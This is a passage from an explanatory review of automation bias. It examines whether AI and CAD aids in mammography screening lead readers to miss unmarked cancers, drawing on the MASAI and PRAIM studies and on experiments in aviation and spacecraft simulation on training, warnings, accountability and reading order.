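The balance may be better with newer software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares how often two versions of Transpara gave a cancer the highest score, 10. Among cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the older version did so for 87.1% and the newer one for 93.5%. The share without a top score fell by half, from 12.9% to 6.5%, which leaves fewer opportunities for omission errors. Among cancers found only after screening, both versions gave the top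 score to about 45%.

### Does AI miss cancers that people can see?

Some of the cancers that AI misses are plainly visible. In the Swedish study that Zeng and colleagues reviewed, radiologists had found all seven of the cancers the AI missed at screening. Six appeared as spiculated masses, which have spikes radiating from the centre and are a classic sign of breast cancer. They were all in dense breasts, where tissue can hide a mass, and the study used an early version of the software.

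In the clearest example, *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection on chest radiographs* (Maiter, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) tested a Samsung product on 5,722 chest X-rays that family doctors in Sheffield had requested. Ninety-two patients had cancer. The researchers report that the software missed 34 of the cancers, 22 of which were visible on the X-ray, although their sensitivity figures imply that it missed 36, of which 24 were visible.

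Most of the visible cancers the software missed were masses more than 3 centimetres across. Its developers had trained it to find nodules, which are smaller. A radiologist might not expect these misses, because it is reasonable to assume that software able to find a small nodule would also find a large mass.

The radiologist who judged which cancers were visible knew that the patients had cancer, so "visible" does not always mean obvious. But the original radiologists, working without the software, had flagged 80% of the visible cancers in their reports, while the software flagged 68%. These were patients whose doctors had ordered an X-ray, not healthy people attending screening, so the miss rate does not apply to mammography.

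### Early CAD in ordinary practice

Test sets can't show whether an aid helps or harms a whole screening programme. Researchers in the United States could study this from the early 2000s, because only some mammography centres had adopted CAD.

Seven facilities in three states began using ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002. Their sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women screened after the change had cancer, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and radiologists ordered about 20% more biopsies per mammogram.

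A larger analysis, summarised in NEJM Clinician, covered 1.6 million mammograms taken at 90 centres from 1998 to 2006. At the centres that adopted CAD, sensitivity did not change, while the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. As in the British CAD trial, CAD may have led readers to find some cancers and miss others, leaving average sensitivity unchanged, but we can't tell from these data whether it did.

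In several of the reader experiments, people recalled fewer women with an aid than without it, which probably explains part of their loss of sensitivity. But American radiologists recalled more women when they used CAD at work, so the losses in those experiments may not be typical of practice.

CAD also looked better when it replaced the second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised English trial, concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers.

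### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on current AI comes from MASAI, a trial in southern Sweden that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The AI system, Transpara, gave each mammogram in the AI group a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

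The radiologists could see the score from the start. They saw marks only on mammograms that scored 8 or more, and only after a first look without the marks. About 70% of the mammograms therefore had a low score and no marks.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings, and 262 in the other group. But these counts leave out missed cancers, which are more likely to show up among interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round.

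*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or about 82 cancers compared with 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The investigators had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met that criterion. The result makes a large net loss of cancers unlikely, but it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

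The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% is hard to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next round without AI. AI may have found them earlier than usual, or found some that would never have caused harm, and some of the difference may be chance. All of the extra cancers count towards sensitivity, including those that would not have become interval cancers after ordinary screening.

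These totals could hide omission errors. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening scored 10. At that rate, 26 to 34 of the 262 cancers in the ordinary group would have scored 9 or less. If low scores made radiologists miss 45% of such cancers, as in Taib and colleagues' experiment, the AI group would have lost 12 to 15. That loss would be several times smaller than the gain of 76 extra cancers found. It would also fit within the confidence interval for interval cancers, which allows for about 17 more with AI.

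Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of omissions. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in only 37. The other 82 cancers were invisible or not yet there, so no reader could have found them. Interval cancers also exclude overlooked cancers that grow slowly enough to remain undiagnosed until the next screening.

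A more direct test would compare how many cancers radiologists found in low-scoring mammograms in each group. MASAI doesn't allow this comparison because the AI never analysed the ordinary group's mammograms. Researchers could make it if they ran the AI on the stored images, but a difference could be due to the reassuring scores in the AI group or to its low-scoring mammograms having one reader instead of two.

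In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, AI and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. But according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists did not see the AI's results. The absence of a flag therefore could not have influenced them, so the study provides no evidence about omission errors.

### The PRAIM study

PRAIM, a German study, has some of the data that MASAI lacks. From July 2021 to February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites read the mammograms of 461,818 women. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each chose whether to use a viewer with AI made by the company Vara.

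The AI tagged 57% of the mammograms "normal". It could raise an alert on the most suspicious 1.5%, but only after the radiologist had judged the mammogram normal. The remaining mammograms had neither a tag nor an alert.

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, and 5.7 when neither did. Recall rates were about the same. The AI's alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway.

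The software also analysed the mammograms of women whose radiologists did not use the AI viewer, so we can compare what happened to "normal" mammograms in the two groups.

| Mammograms the AI tagged "normal" | AI viewer used | AI viewer not used |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent for discussion by several radiologists | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
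| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

If radiologists using AI had found cancers at the same rate as the others, they would have found about 36 instead of 20. Omission errors would produce such a shortfall, but the study did not assign radiologists to a viewer at random. Some read the "normal" mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to other software, which had better tools for examining suspicious images. If they also switched when they noticed something suspicious on a "normal" mammogram, those cancers would count in the group without AI. Some radiologists in that group may also have seen the tag in their worklist before switching.

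The recall figures are some evidence against omission errors. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag "may exploit automation bias" to prevent needless recalls, but in these unadjusted figures, radiologists using AI were no less likely to recall a woman with a "normal" tag than those working without it. They read tagged mammograms in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for mammograms with neither a tag nor an alert. This is weak evidence that they searched less, because easy images take less time anyway and the study has no reading times without AI.

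Even if radiologists had relied completely on the "normal" tag, they would have missed few of the cancers they found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged "normal" in the AI group, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything. Only about 2% of the cancers found without the AI viewer were on mammograms that the AI tagged "normal".

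The calculation doesn't cover the roughly 40% of mammograms with neither a tag nor an alert. Radiologists who expect the AI to alert them if they miss an obvious cancer might search these mammograms less carefully. The overall detection rate was still higher with AI, even after accounting for any cancers missed this way. But the 2025 results do not include interval cancers, which Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine after two to three years of follow-up.

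## Why did training reduce commission errors but not omission errors?

If people too readily assume that nothing is wrong when an aid flags nothing, the simplest remedy is to warn them. Aviation Today reported in 2000 that Skitka considered pointing out the potential errors during training the most immediate step. Her group had already tried this with students. According to the abstract of *Automation bias and errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, training about automation bias "successfully reduced commission, but not omission, errors".

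### The experiment

Skitka gives a fuller account in her report to NASA. The students did the same simplified flight task as in the 1999 study, but all of them had the automated aid. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

The 144 students worked as 48 pairs and 48 solo operators. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. As in 1999, the experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail.

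A third of the pairs and solo operators were told only that they could check the aid's instructions, a third were told that they must, and a third were also given an explanation of omission and commission errors.

| What the students heard | Average commission errors (out of six) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| You can check the aid's instructions | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| You must check every instruction | 3.31 | 2.12 |
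| You must check every instruction, and here are the two errors people make and how to avoid them | 2.59 | 1.72 |

Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

Skitka reports that students who heard the explanation made significantly fewer commission errors than either of the other groups. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and nothing the researchers tried changed that number significantly. Neither working in pairs nor seeing the "Verify" prompt significantly affected commission errors.

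In training, students were taught what omission errors are and how to prevent them, by watching the gauges and the map even when the aid announced nothing. The advice was right, but there is no sign that it helped.

### Two accounts of the same result

The group had described the student experiment in a 1998 conference paper. In the abstract, they wrote that training about automation bias had reduced students' omission errors, and they did not mention a reduction in commission errors.

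The 1998 abstract probably names the wrong error. In the NASA report, Skitka gives the average number of commission errors for each kind of training, and these averages fall as the training gets more explicit. She writes in the discussion that the training had no effect on omission errors. The abstract of the 2000 journal article matches her account. However, the NASA report doesn't give the same averages for omission errors, so readers can't check that result from its figures.

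### Could the experiment have missed an effect?

A non-significant result can mean that the training had no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Commission errors fell by about a third, from 3.84 to 2.59. The same proportional reduction would lower omission errors by about 0.60 from an average of 1.85.

Each pair counts as one unit, because only the pilot pressed the buttons, so there were 96 units, or 32 for each kind of training. With a standard deviation of 1.81, the standard error of the difference between two groups is:

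1.81 × √(1/32 + 1/32) = 0.45

To be significant at the usual 5% level, a difference has to be at least about 1.96 standard errors, or 0.89 omission errors. If the true reduction was 0.60 errors, or one-third, the experiment had only about a 27% chance of detecting it. The chance was even lower if the researchers corrected for comparing three groups.

This calculation is approximate because it treats error counts as if they followed a bell curve, but the experiment was clearly too small to rule out a useful effect. Even if two groups had made the same number of omission errors, a true reduction of nearly half would have been within the margin of error. The experiment would have needed about 140 pairs or solo operators for each kind of training to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-third reduction.

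The experiment provides some evidence against a very large effect of training on omission errors. If training had prevented as many omission errors as commission errors, 1.25 per unit, the researchers would have had about a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect. But students made fewer omission errors to begin with, so preventing that many would have meant eliminating two-thirds of them.

Skitka also reports no test of whether training reduced commission errors more than omission errors. Finding a significant effect on one but not the other does not show that the effects differ, because the effect on omission errors could be nearly as large but harder to measure.

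The evidence on commission errors is also weaker than it looks. Skitka reports an F ratio of 12.80 for the effect of training. An F ratio compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and a larger value is stronger evidence that the groups differ. The averages and standard deviations in the table give a ratio of only about 3.8 (12.6 between groups divided by 3.35 within them). The reported 12.80 is close to the between-group variation, so Skitka may have reported that number instead of the ratio.

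An F ratio of 3.8 is still statistically significant (p is about 0.03), so the training probably did reduce commission errors. But the explanation may have worked no better than an order to check. The gap between students who heard the explanation and students who were only ordered to check was 0.72 errors, which on these figures could easily be chance (p is about 0.12).

### Why didn't a second person help?

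The result for pairs is more informative. If solo operators made the average number of omission errors, they missed about 31% of the silent events. If a co-pilot were just as watchful and the two people's lapses were unrelated, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, and pairs would average about 0.6 omission errors instead of 1.85. With 48 pairs and 48 solo operators, the experiment had more than a 90% chance of detecting a drop that large, so the co-pilots evidently fell well short of being an independent second check.

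The multiplication problems may be one reason, since they took the co-pilots' eyes off the screen. A co-pilot who did notice a gauge in its red zone also had to alert the pilot in time to press the button. Skitka discusses another possibility, that people make less effort when they share a task. She cites a 1989 experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen. Those working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone.

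Two people don't reliably catch each other's errors in real cockpits either. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) reports observations from 60 flights at three airlines. When monitoring, captains caught 27.9% of the deviations that first officers made while flying the aircraft, and first officers caught 12.1% of those that captains made. The observers could not tell whether a pilot had missed a deviation or had noticed it and kept quiet, so some of the gap may come from first officers' reluctance to challenge a superior.

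Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with two-person crews of professional pilots, who still made both kinds of error. No pilots worked alone, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse that way.

### A moment to check

Skitka concluded that people make both omission and commission errors because they stop looking at the gauges and the map. If so, we would expect training to reduce both, but it reduced only commission errors. If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that preventing omission errors takes much more work.

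When the aid gives an instruction, the student knows when to check and what to look at. If the aid reports that a gauge is in its red zone, the student can glance at that gauge to see whether it is. When the aid fails to announce an event, the student has no prompt to look and can catch the event only by continuing to check everything, including during the long stretches when nothing is wrong.

The 1999 version of the task gives a rough idea of the difference in effort. The aid gave 94 instructions, six of them wrong, so a student who checked every instruction would find an error about once in 16 checks. A student had to look at the gauges at least 400 times over the eight flights to be sure of catching every ten-second gauge event without the aid's help. The aid missed only four gauge events, so about one look in 100 would find one. The student also had to steer throughout.

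The training experiment had the same number of failures in half as many flights, so both kinds of checking would have found a problem more often. Still, students who followed the advice about omission errors would usually have looked at the gauges and found nothing wrong. They could easily have started out intending to keep checking, then looked less and less often.

Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) conclude in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* that urging pilots to stay vigilant will not work. They report that performance on monitoring tasks can drop considerably in as little as 15 minutes, and that fatigue, interruptions and wandering thoughts make it worse. Their review covers monitoring in general and did not test Skitka's training, but its conclusion fits her result.

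People may also stop monitoring without noticing. Berman and Dismukes point out that automation is so reliable that pilots probably don't realise when they are no longer actively watching the aircraft. The observers saw 67 instances of pilots looking elsewhere when they should have been watching it, most often while the autopilot was flying.

Crews on the 60 flights corrected more than 35% of deviations in primary procedures, such as setting up equipment, and about 14% of those in checklists, but only about 6% of those in monitoring. A likely explanation is that a switch in the wrong position stays there for someone to find, but when a pilot looks away for a minute, there is nothing to find afterward. More than half of the monitoring deviations were omitted callouts, and some of these may have been deliberate, since a busy pilot may reasonably skip a routine callout to answer air traffic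 control.

### What people do when they see both sources

This explanation assumes that people make commission errors mainly because they don't check. They could instead check the gauges, see that the aid is wrong, and believe it anyway. Skitka tested this with written scenarios that showed students both the aid's message and the gauge readings, so that nobody could fail to look.

In one study, 70 students imagined hearing a loud bang while flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the situation, which varied the reliability of the computer and of the gauges (from 50% upwards) and the distance to the nearest airport.

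Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group favoured neither source. They usually chose whichever was more reliable, and the distance to the airport made no difference.

Many individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, which Skitka takes as a sign that some students preferred the gauges and others the computer. But that preference may have mattered only as a tie-breaker. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 versions, the gauges in another six, and the two were equally reliable in the remaining six. A student who always chose the more reliable source would score +0.33 by siding with the computer in every tie, or −0.33 by siding with the gauges.

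The aircraft scenario suggests that people use accurate information sensibly when they have it in front of them, so commission errors in the flight task more likely came from a failure to check. The evidence is indirect, though, because the students in the aircraft scenario had no joystick to distract them and knew the exact reliability of each source.

Both sources in that scenario called for action. In another scenario, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear power plant where only one source called for action. For half of them, the computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed the reactor overheating, but the computer raised no alarm and, when asked to check again, reported that all systems were fine.

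On the same scale from −1 to +1, the average was 0.36 when the computer indicated a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The students therefore followed whichever source indicated a shutdown in a little over two-thirds of their choices. A similar study, in which 69 students considered a car that might be overheating, also found a preference for action, but only when the driver was in a safe neighbourhood where it was easy to stop.

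The nuclear result supports the explanation for omission errors. Most students who saw the warning on the gauges acted on it even though the aid had given an explicit all-clear, so an aid's silence alone is unlikely to make people ignore a gauge they have seen.

The same result complicates the explanation for commission errors. Students who knew the gauges were normal still often followed the computer when it called for a shutdown. A wrong instruction in the flight task also called for action, so some students may have checked it and obeyed anyway. Real pilots can also look at an indicator without taking it in. Berman and Dismukes describe a captain who looked straight at a switch and said it was on when it was off.

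### Why the "Verify" prompt should have worked

If commission errors fell because an instruction gives people a moment to check, showing the word "Verify" at that moment should have reduced them further, but it had no significant effect. Perhaps the students soon stopped noticing the word because it accompanied every instruction, right or wrong. They may also have needed a reason to check, which they got from the explanation of the two errors but not from the prompt. A moment to check may therefore be necessary but not enough on its own.

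The training could also have reduced commission errors by making students more suspicious of the aid, without making them check more. A student who hears that people rely too much on aids may become slower to obey them. Hesitating is enough to avoid a commission error, but it doesn't help the student notice an event that the aid has missed.

If the training had only made students more suspicious, without making them check more, they would also have ignored some correct instructions and responded correctly to fewer events overall. Skitka does not report how students did on the ordinary events in this experiment, so it's unclear whether the training improved their judgement or just made them less compliant.

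Mammogram readers have to make a decision about every woman, so even a case with no marks gives them a chance to check. They can check a false mark by looking again at one spot, but to check that the software has missed nothing, they have to search all the images again because they don't know where to look. Training might help readers who cut their search short, but a reminder to keep looking would do little for those who see an unmarked cancer and judge it harmless.

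## Have other kinds of training or instruction reduced omission errors?

Parasuraman and Manzey wrote in their 2010 review that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", which is a stronger claim than Skitka's experiment supports. Taken literally, the claim is hard to refute, because even one error after training would be consistent with it. For an airline or a hospital, it matters more whether training can make omission errors much rarer. At least one experiment, which Manzey helped run two years before the review appeared, suggests that it can.

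### Stronger warnings

A general warning is not enough to prevent omission errors. In her first experiment, Skitka told the aided students that the aid could miss events, and they still missed 41% of the events it did not flag. She gave all of them the same warning, so we can't tell from her results whether it helped a little.

Researchers at the University of Warwick varied the warning in three experiments, each with 40 volunteers who had no medical training. They pasted masses into normal mammograms and taught the volunteers to recognise them. A red box represented a CAD mark. When an image contained a mass, the box surrounded it 60% of the time, appeared somewhere else 20% of the time, and was absent 20% of the time. A quarter of the normal images also had a box.

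In the first experiment, half of the volunteers read that the marks greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that the marks were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The second experiment used blunter messages. One group read that the marks had accurately predicted where cancers were, and was told to use them. The other group read that people rely on the marks and fail to search properly, and that the marks are often wrong, and was told to ignore them. The third experiment repeated these messages but put a cancer in only 10% of the images, down from half.

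| | Mild message, mass in 50% of images | Strong message, cancer in 50% | Strong message, cancer in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed masses, box in the wrong place | No significant difference | Fewer with the warning (p = 0.04) | No significant difference |
| Missed masses, no box | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| False alarms on normal images with a box | No significant difference | Fewer with the warning (p = 0.03) | Fewer with the warning (p = 0.005) |

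The strong warning reduced commission errors both times, as Skitka's training had. It reduced omission errors only when cancers were common and the box was in the wrong place. The warned group then missed fewer cancers, by about 0.7 standard deviations. When there was no box, the two groups differed by about 0.2 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

A likely reason is that people who have been warned about the marks can doubt a box and look at the rest of the image, but an image without a box gives them nothing to doubt. But the experiments were small. With 20 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, so they could have missed a moderate benefit on images without a box.

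It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the warning. The comparison group was told to use the marks, and no group had neutral instructions, so praising the marks may have increased errors as much as criticising them reduced errors.

A screening programme would not buy software and then tell its readers to ignore it. The volunteers who were told to ignore it did not fully do so, since they still missed fewer cancers when the box was in the right place. In the second experiment, they also spent less than two seconds on an average image, whereas Taib and colleagues' readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks. A warning that makes hasty volunteers look again may not help professionals who already do so.

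### Letting people see the aid fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, an aid normally raised an alarm, named the cause and listed what to do. The students also had two smaller tasks, one of which was to write down a reading every minute.

The students could check the aid at any time, but they had to click on a reading to see it, and it disappeared after ten seconds. This let the computer record which readings each student looked at, including when the aid reported nothing.

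The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid handled ten faults perfectly for half of the students, but failed to announce two of the ten for the other half. The experimenters asked this second group to record every fault they noticed, and told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done.

The test that followed lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid did not flag the tenth and thirteenth, and it misdiagnosed the last. Bahner and colleagues counted an omission error if the student had not acknowledged the fault before a reading passed its outer limit, so some of the errors may have been late detections.

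| | Warning only | Warning and missed alerts in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Omission errors at the first silent fault | 80% | 18% |
| Omission errors at the second silent fault | 22% | 18% |
| Commission errors at the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The difference at the first silent fault is very large, but it comes from only 21 students. Eight of the ten who had only the warning missed the fault, compared with two of the 11 who had seen the aid fail. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 19 to 81 percentage points. Bahner and colleagues analyzed 23 students after excluding one for ignoring instructions, but two of the 23 seem to be missing from this comparison. Even if both had only the warning and caught the fault, the difference would still be statistically significant (p = 0.03 on the one-sided test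 the researchers used).

This is a counterexample to the strong interpretation of the 2010 claim. It also weakens the most natural explanation of Skitka's result, that people who intend to keep checking a system soon stop when it flags nothing. The students who had seen the aid fail opened about a third more readings than the others while nothing seemed to be wrong, and checking did not decline significantly over the first nine faults.

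The extra checking may not be the whole explanation, however. Students who missed the first silent fault had not checked the system significantly less than those who caught it, though about ten students in each group is too few to rule out a real difference. Students who had seen the aid fail may also have been quicker to recognise an odd reading as a fault.

### Finding out about the failure

On the second silent fault, the students who had only heard a warning did almost as well as the others. Most of them had missed the first one, and they seem to have learned from that what they had not learned from the warning.

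Skitka's students had six events to learn from that the aid did not flag, and they still missed many of them. One possible reason is that the gauges returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who was looking elsewhere would never learn that anything had happened. In the spacecraft simulation, by contrast, an unrepaired fault kept pushing the readings further from normal, so the student would eventually see it.

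Mammogram readers are in the same position as Skitka's students, or a worse one. In the second CAD experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, several readers did not notice that the software was missing far more cancers than before. The readers were exposed to many of its failures, but no one told them afterwards which cancers it had missed, whereas the experimenters gave the engineering students this kind of feedback.

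The feedback may therefore have mattered as much as the failures. Keeping a record of faults may have helped too, since it gave students a reason to look for faults themselves. Bahner and colleagues' experiment can't separate the effects of these parts of the training.

### Missed alerts and wrong diagnoses

Seeing the aid miss faults did not reduce commission errors. About three-quarters of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, whichever training they had. On average, they had been checking only 60% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, and this did not differ between the groups.

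Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory in which some participants were shown wrong diagnoses during training instead of missed alerts. These participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning, but they did not look at the system more often when the aid was silent. The earlier experiment measured commission errors, not omission errors, so the two experiments can be compared only on checking.

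People in these two experiments learned to distrust the part of the aid that they had seen fail. Training that demonstrates only wrong advice would therefore not reduce omission errors. This could explain some of the discouraging results with training, and it suggests checking whether any course on automation bias includes cases in which the aid reports nothing but something is wrong.

A wrong diagnosis differs slightly from a false mark on a mammogram, because an aid that named the wrong cause was still right that there was a fault. In the experiments by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms made people rely less on both an aid's alarms and its silence. Readers who see false marks all day may therefore trust an unmarked image a little less. If so, this distrust was not enough to protect the readers in the CAD and AI experiments, who had seen plenty of false marks and still missed more of the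 unmarked cancers.

### How long does the lesson last?

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used the same kind of simulation to study how the effect of a failure changes over time. The experiment divided 88 engineering students into four groups of 22. For two of the groups, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start, then worked correctly for either five or 20 faults before giving another wrong diagnosis at the end. The aid never missed a fault, so the experiment measured only commission errors.

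| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 followed it | 0 of 22 followed it |
| 20 | 3 of 22 followed it | 2 of 22 followed it |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The early failure reduced commission errors overall by a statistically significant amount. It also sharply reduced students' trust in the aid, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their more thorough checking did not decline as their trust recovered. Over the two-hour session, students who had seen an early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed to confirm each diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust.

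The results for errors are less encouraging, because nearly all of the benefit came from the groups with five correct diagnoses. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one student. These numbers are too small to show whether the benefit lasted.

Two hours is also very short compared with a career in screening. With early CAD, a reader would see an unmarked cancer only about once in 1,300 mammograms. If readers need regular reminders that the software misses cancers, they will not get them often enough in ordinary work, even if someone points out every missed cancer.

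People can also check readings out of habit, without paying attention. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed, and five had. When Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been, four of those five could not report them correctly. Three recalled a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the actual flow was much lower. Only one of the 11 followed the aid despite knowing about all the contradictory evidence.

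In the first of the same paper's two experiments, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. They spent no longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down. Training that makes people check more often can fail if they look at the readings expecting them to match the aid's diagnosis. The same could happen to a reader who goes over an unmarked mammogram expecting it to be normal.

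### Making people accountable

Another approach is to hold people accountable. In an experiment that Skitka's group published in 2000, students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. This is a second result that conflicts with the claim that instructions can't help.

By contrast, making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues. But the pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. The abstracts of the pilot and student studies do not separate omission errors from commission errors, so neither is clear evidence about omissions alone.

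One reason for the difference may be that pilots already expect to be held accountable for what happens in the cockpit, so an experimenter who tells them this adds little. Students taking part for course credit may not have thought about accountability before.

Like the questionnaire results from Skitka's flight task, the link between feeling accountable and making fewer errors is a correlation based on what people said afterwards, so it can't show that feeling accountable made the pilots check. Mosier and colleagues also looked for this pattern only after the planned comparison had failed to show an effect, which makes a chance finding more likely. An organisation can't order its staff to feel accountable, and the pilots' results suggest that holding people officially accountable does not reliably produce the feeling.

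The effect probably depends on what people think they will have to justify. In the Rhode Island chest X-ray experiment, radiologists missed somewhat more of the wrongly labelled cancers when they believed the AI's result would stay on file, though the difference could be chance. Someone accountable for finding cancers has a reason to search an unmarked image, but having to justify departing from the software's advice is a reason not to.

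### Is awareness enough?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which generally include software for reading medical images. Providers must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. The article does not specify how providers should do this.

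The experiments give little reason to expect awareness alone to reduce omission errors. Bahner and colleagues' students knew that the aid could fail and that they should check it, but eight out of ten still missed the first silent fault. Skitka's students underrated their aid, and the pilots who shut down an engine over a false fire message agreed afterwards that the message alone was not enough. All of these people had roughly the right belief about automation, but the belief did not come to mind, or did not change what they did, when the aid failed.

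A training course can also meet the wording of Article 14 without covering omissions. The Act refers to over-reliance on a system's output, which most people would take to mean its marks, scores and recommendations. A course about wrong recommendations would fit that wording, but the spacecraft experiments suggest it would mainly reduce commission errors.

The same article also requires that overseers be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations. This is closer to what worked in the spacecraft simulation. In mammography, readers could review past cases, including cancers their own software left unmarked, and learn after each case what they and the software missed. The cases should come from the product in use, because its misses can be as hard to predict as those in the Sheffield study, where the software overlooked large masses.

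The benefit may not be as large as it was for the engineering students. They were monitoring readings that clearly showed a fault to anyone who looked, so they only needed to look more. But some readers miss an unmarked cancer because they see it and judge it harmless. Practice with such cases might teach them which harmless-looking areas deserve more suspicion, or it might just make them more suspicious of everything.

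The second outcome would lead readers to recall more healthy women (383 for each extra cancer found in the imaginary screening programme), because they would be more suspicious of unmarked cases. The simulation did not measure any such harm, and an extra look at a hidden reading took only one click. A training set in which the software misses a fifth of the cancers, as the aid missed a fifth of the faults in Bahner and colleagues' training, could also lead readers to overestimate how often it fails. A trial of such training should therefore count false recalls as well as missed cancers, and test readers again months later, when the examples are no longer fresh in their minds.

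## Which changes to the workflow or the display reduce omission errors?

Training relies on readers to keep searching when the software flags nothing. A workflow change can instead make them search before they see the software's output, as the makers of early CAD intended.

### Reading first

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared the two orders. Twenty volunteers with no training in radiology each judged 1,000 mammograms both ways, and 100 of the images contained a cancer. As in the Warwick experiments on warnings, a red box surrounded 60% of the cancers, was in the wrong place for 20%, and was absent for 20%. In one condition, any box was on the screen from the start. In the other, the volunteers first said whether there was a cancer, then saw the image again with any box and answered again.

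| Images | Effect of reading first |
|---|---|
| All cancers | Misses fell from 29% to 21% (p = 0.003) |
| Cancers, box in the right place | Misses rose from 6% to 11% (p = 0.005) |
| Cancers, box in the wrong place | Misses fell (p < 0.001) |
| Cancers, no box | No significant difference (p = 0.14) |
| Normal images | No significant difference in false alarms |

Kunar shows the miss rates for misplaced and absent boxes only in a graph, but the overall averages allow a rough estimate for the two combined. If those averages weight the three kinds of cancer image equally, volunteers missed about 41% of cancers with a misplaced or absent box when boxes were shown from the start, and 26% when they read the image first. If the averages weight every image equally, the figures are about 64% and 36%.

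Most of that gain came from misplaced boxes. The experiment doesn't show that reading first helps when an image has no marks. But with 20 people, it had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if it was fairly large, about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so it could have missed a smaller one.

If an independent first search had protected the volunteers, it should have helped with both kinds of failure. Kunar suggests instead that volunteers who had overlooked a cancer saw a box appear, assumed the software had found something, and changed their answer. Their second answers took about half a second on average, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first, so they can't have done much more searching. They only had to say whether there was a cancer, not where, so a "yes" prompted by a box over healthy tissue counted as a detection.

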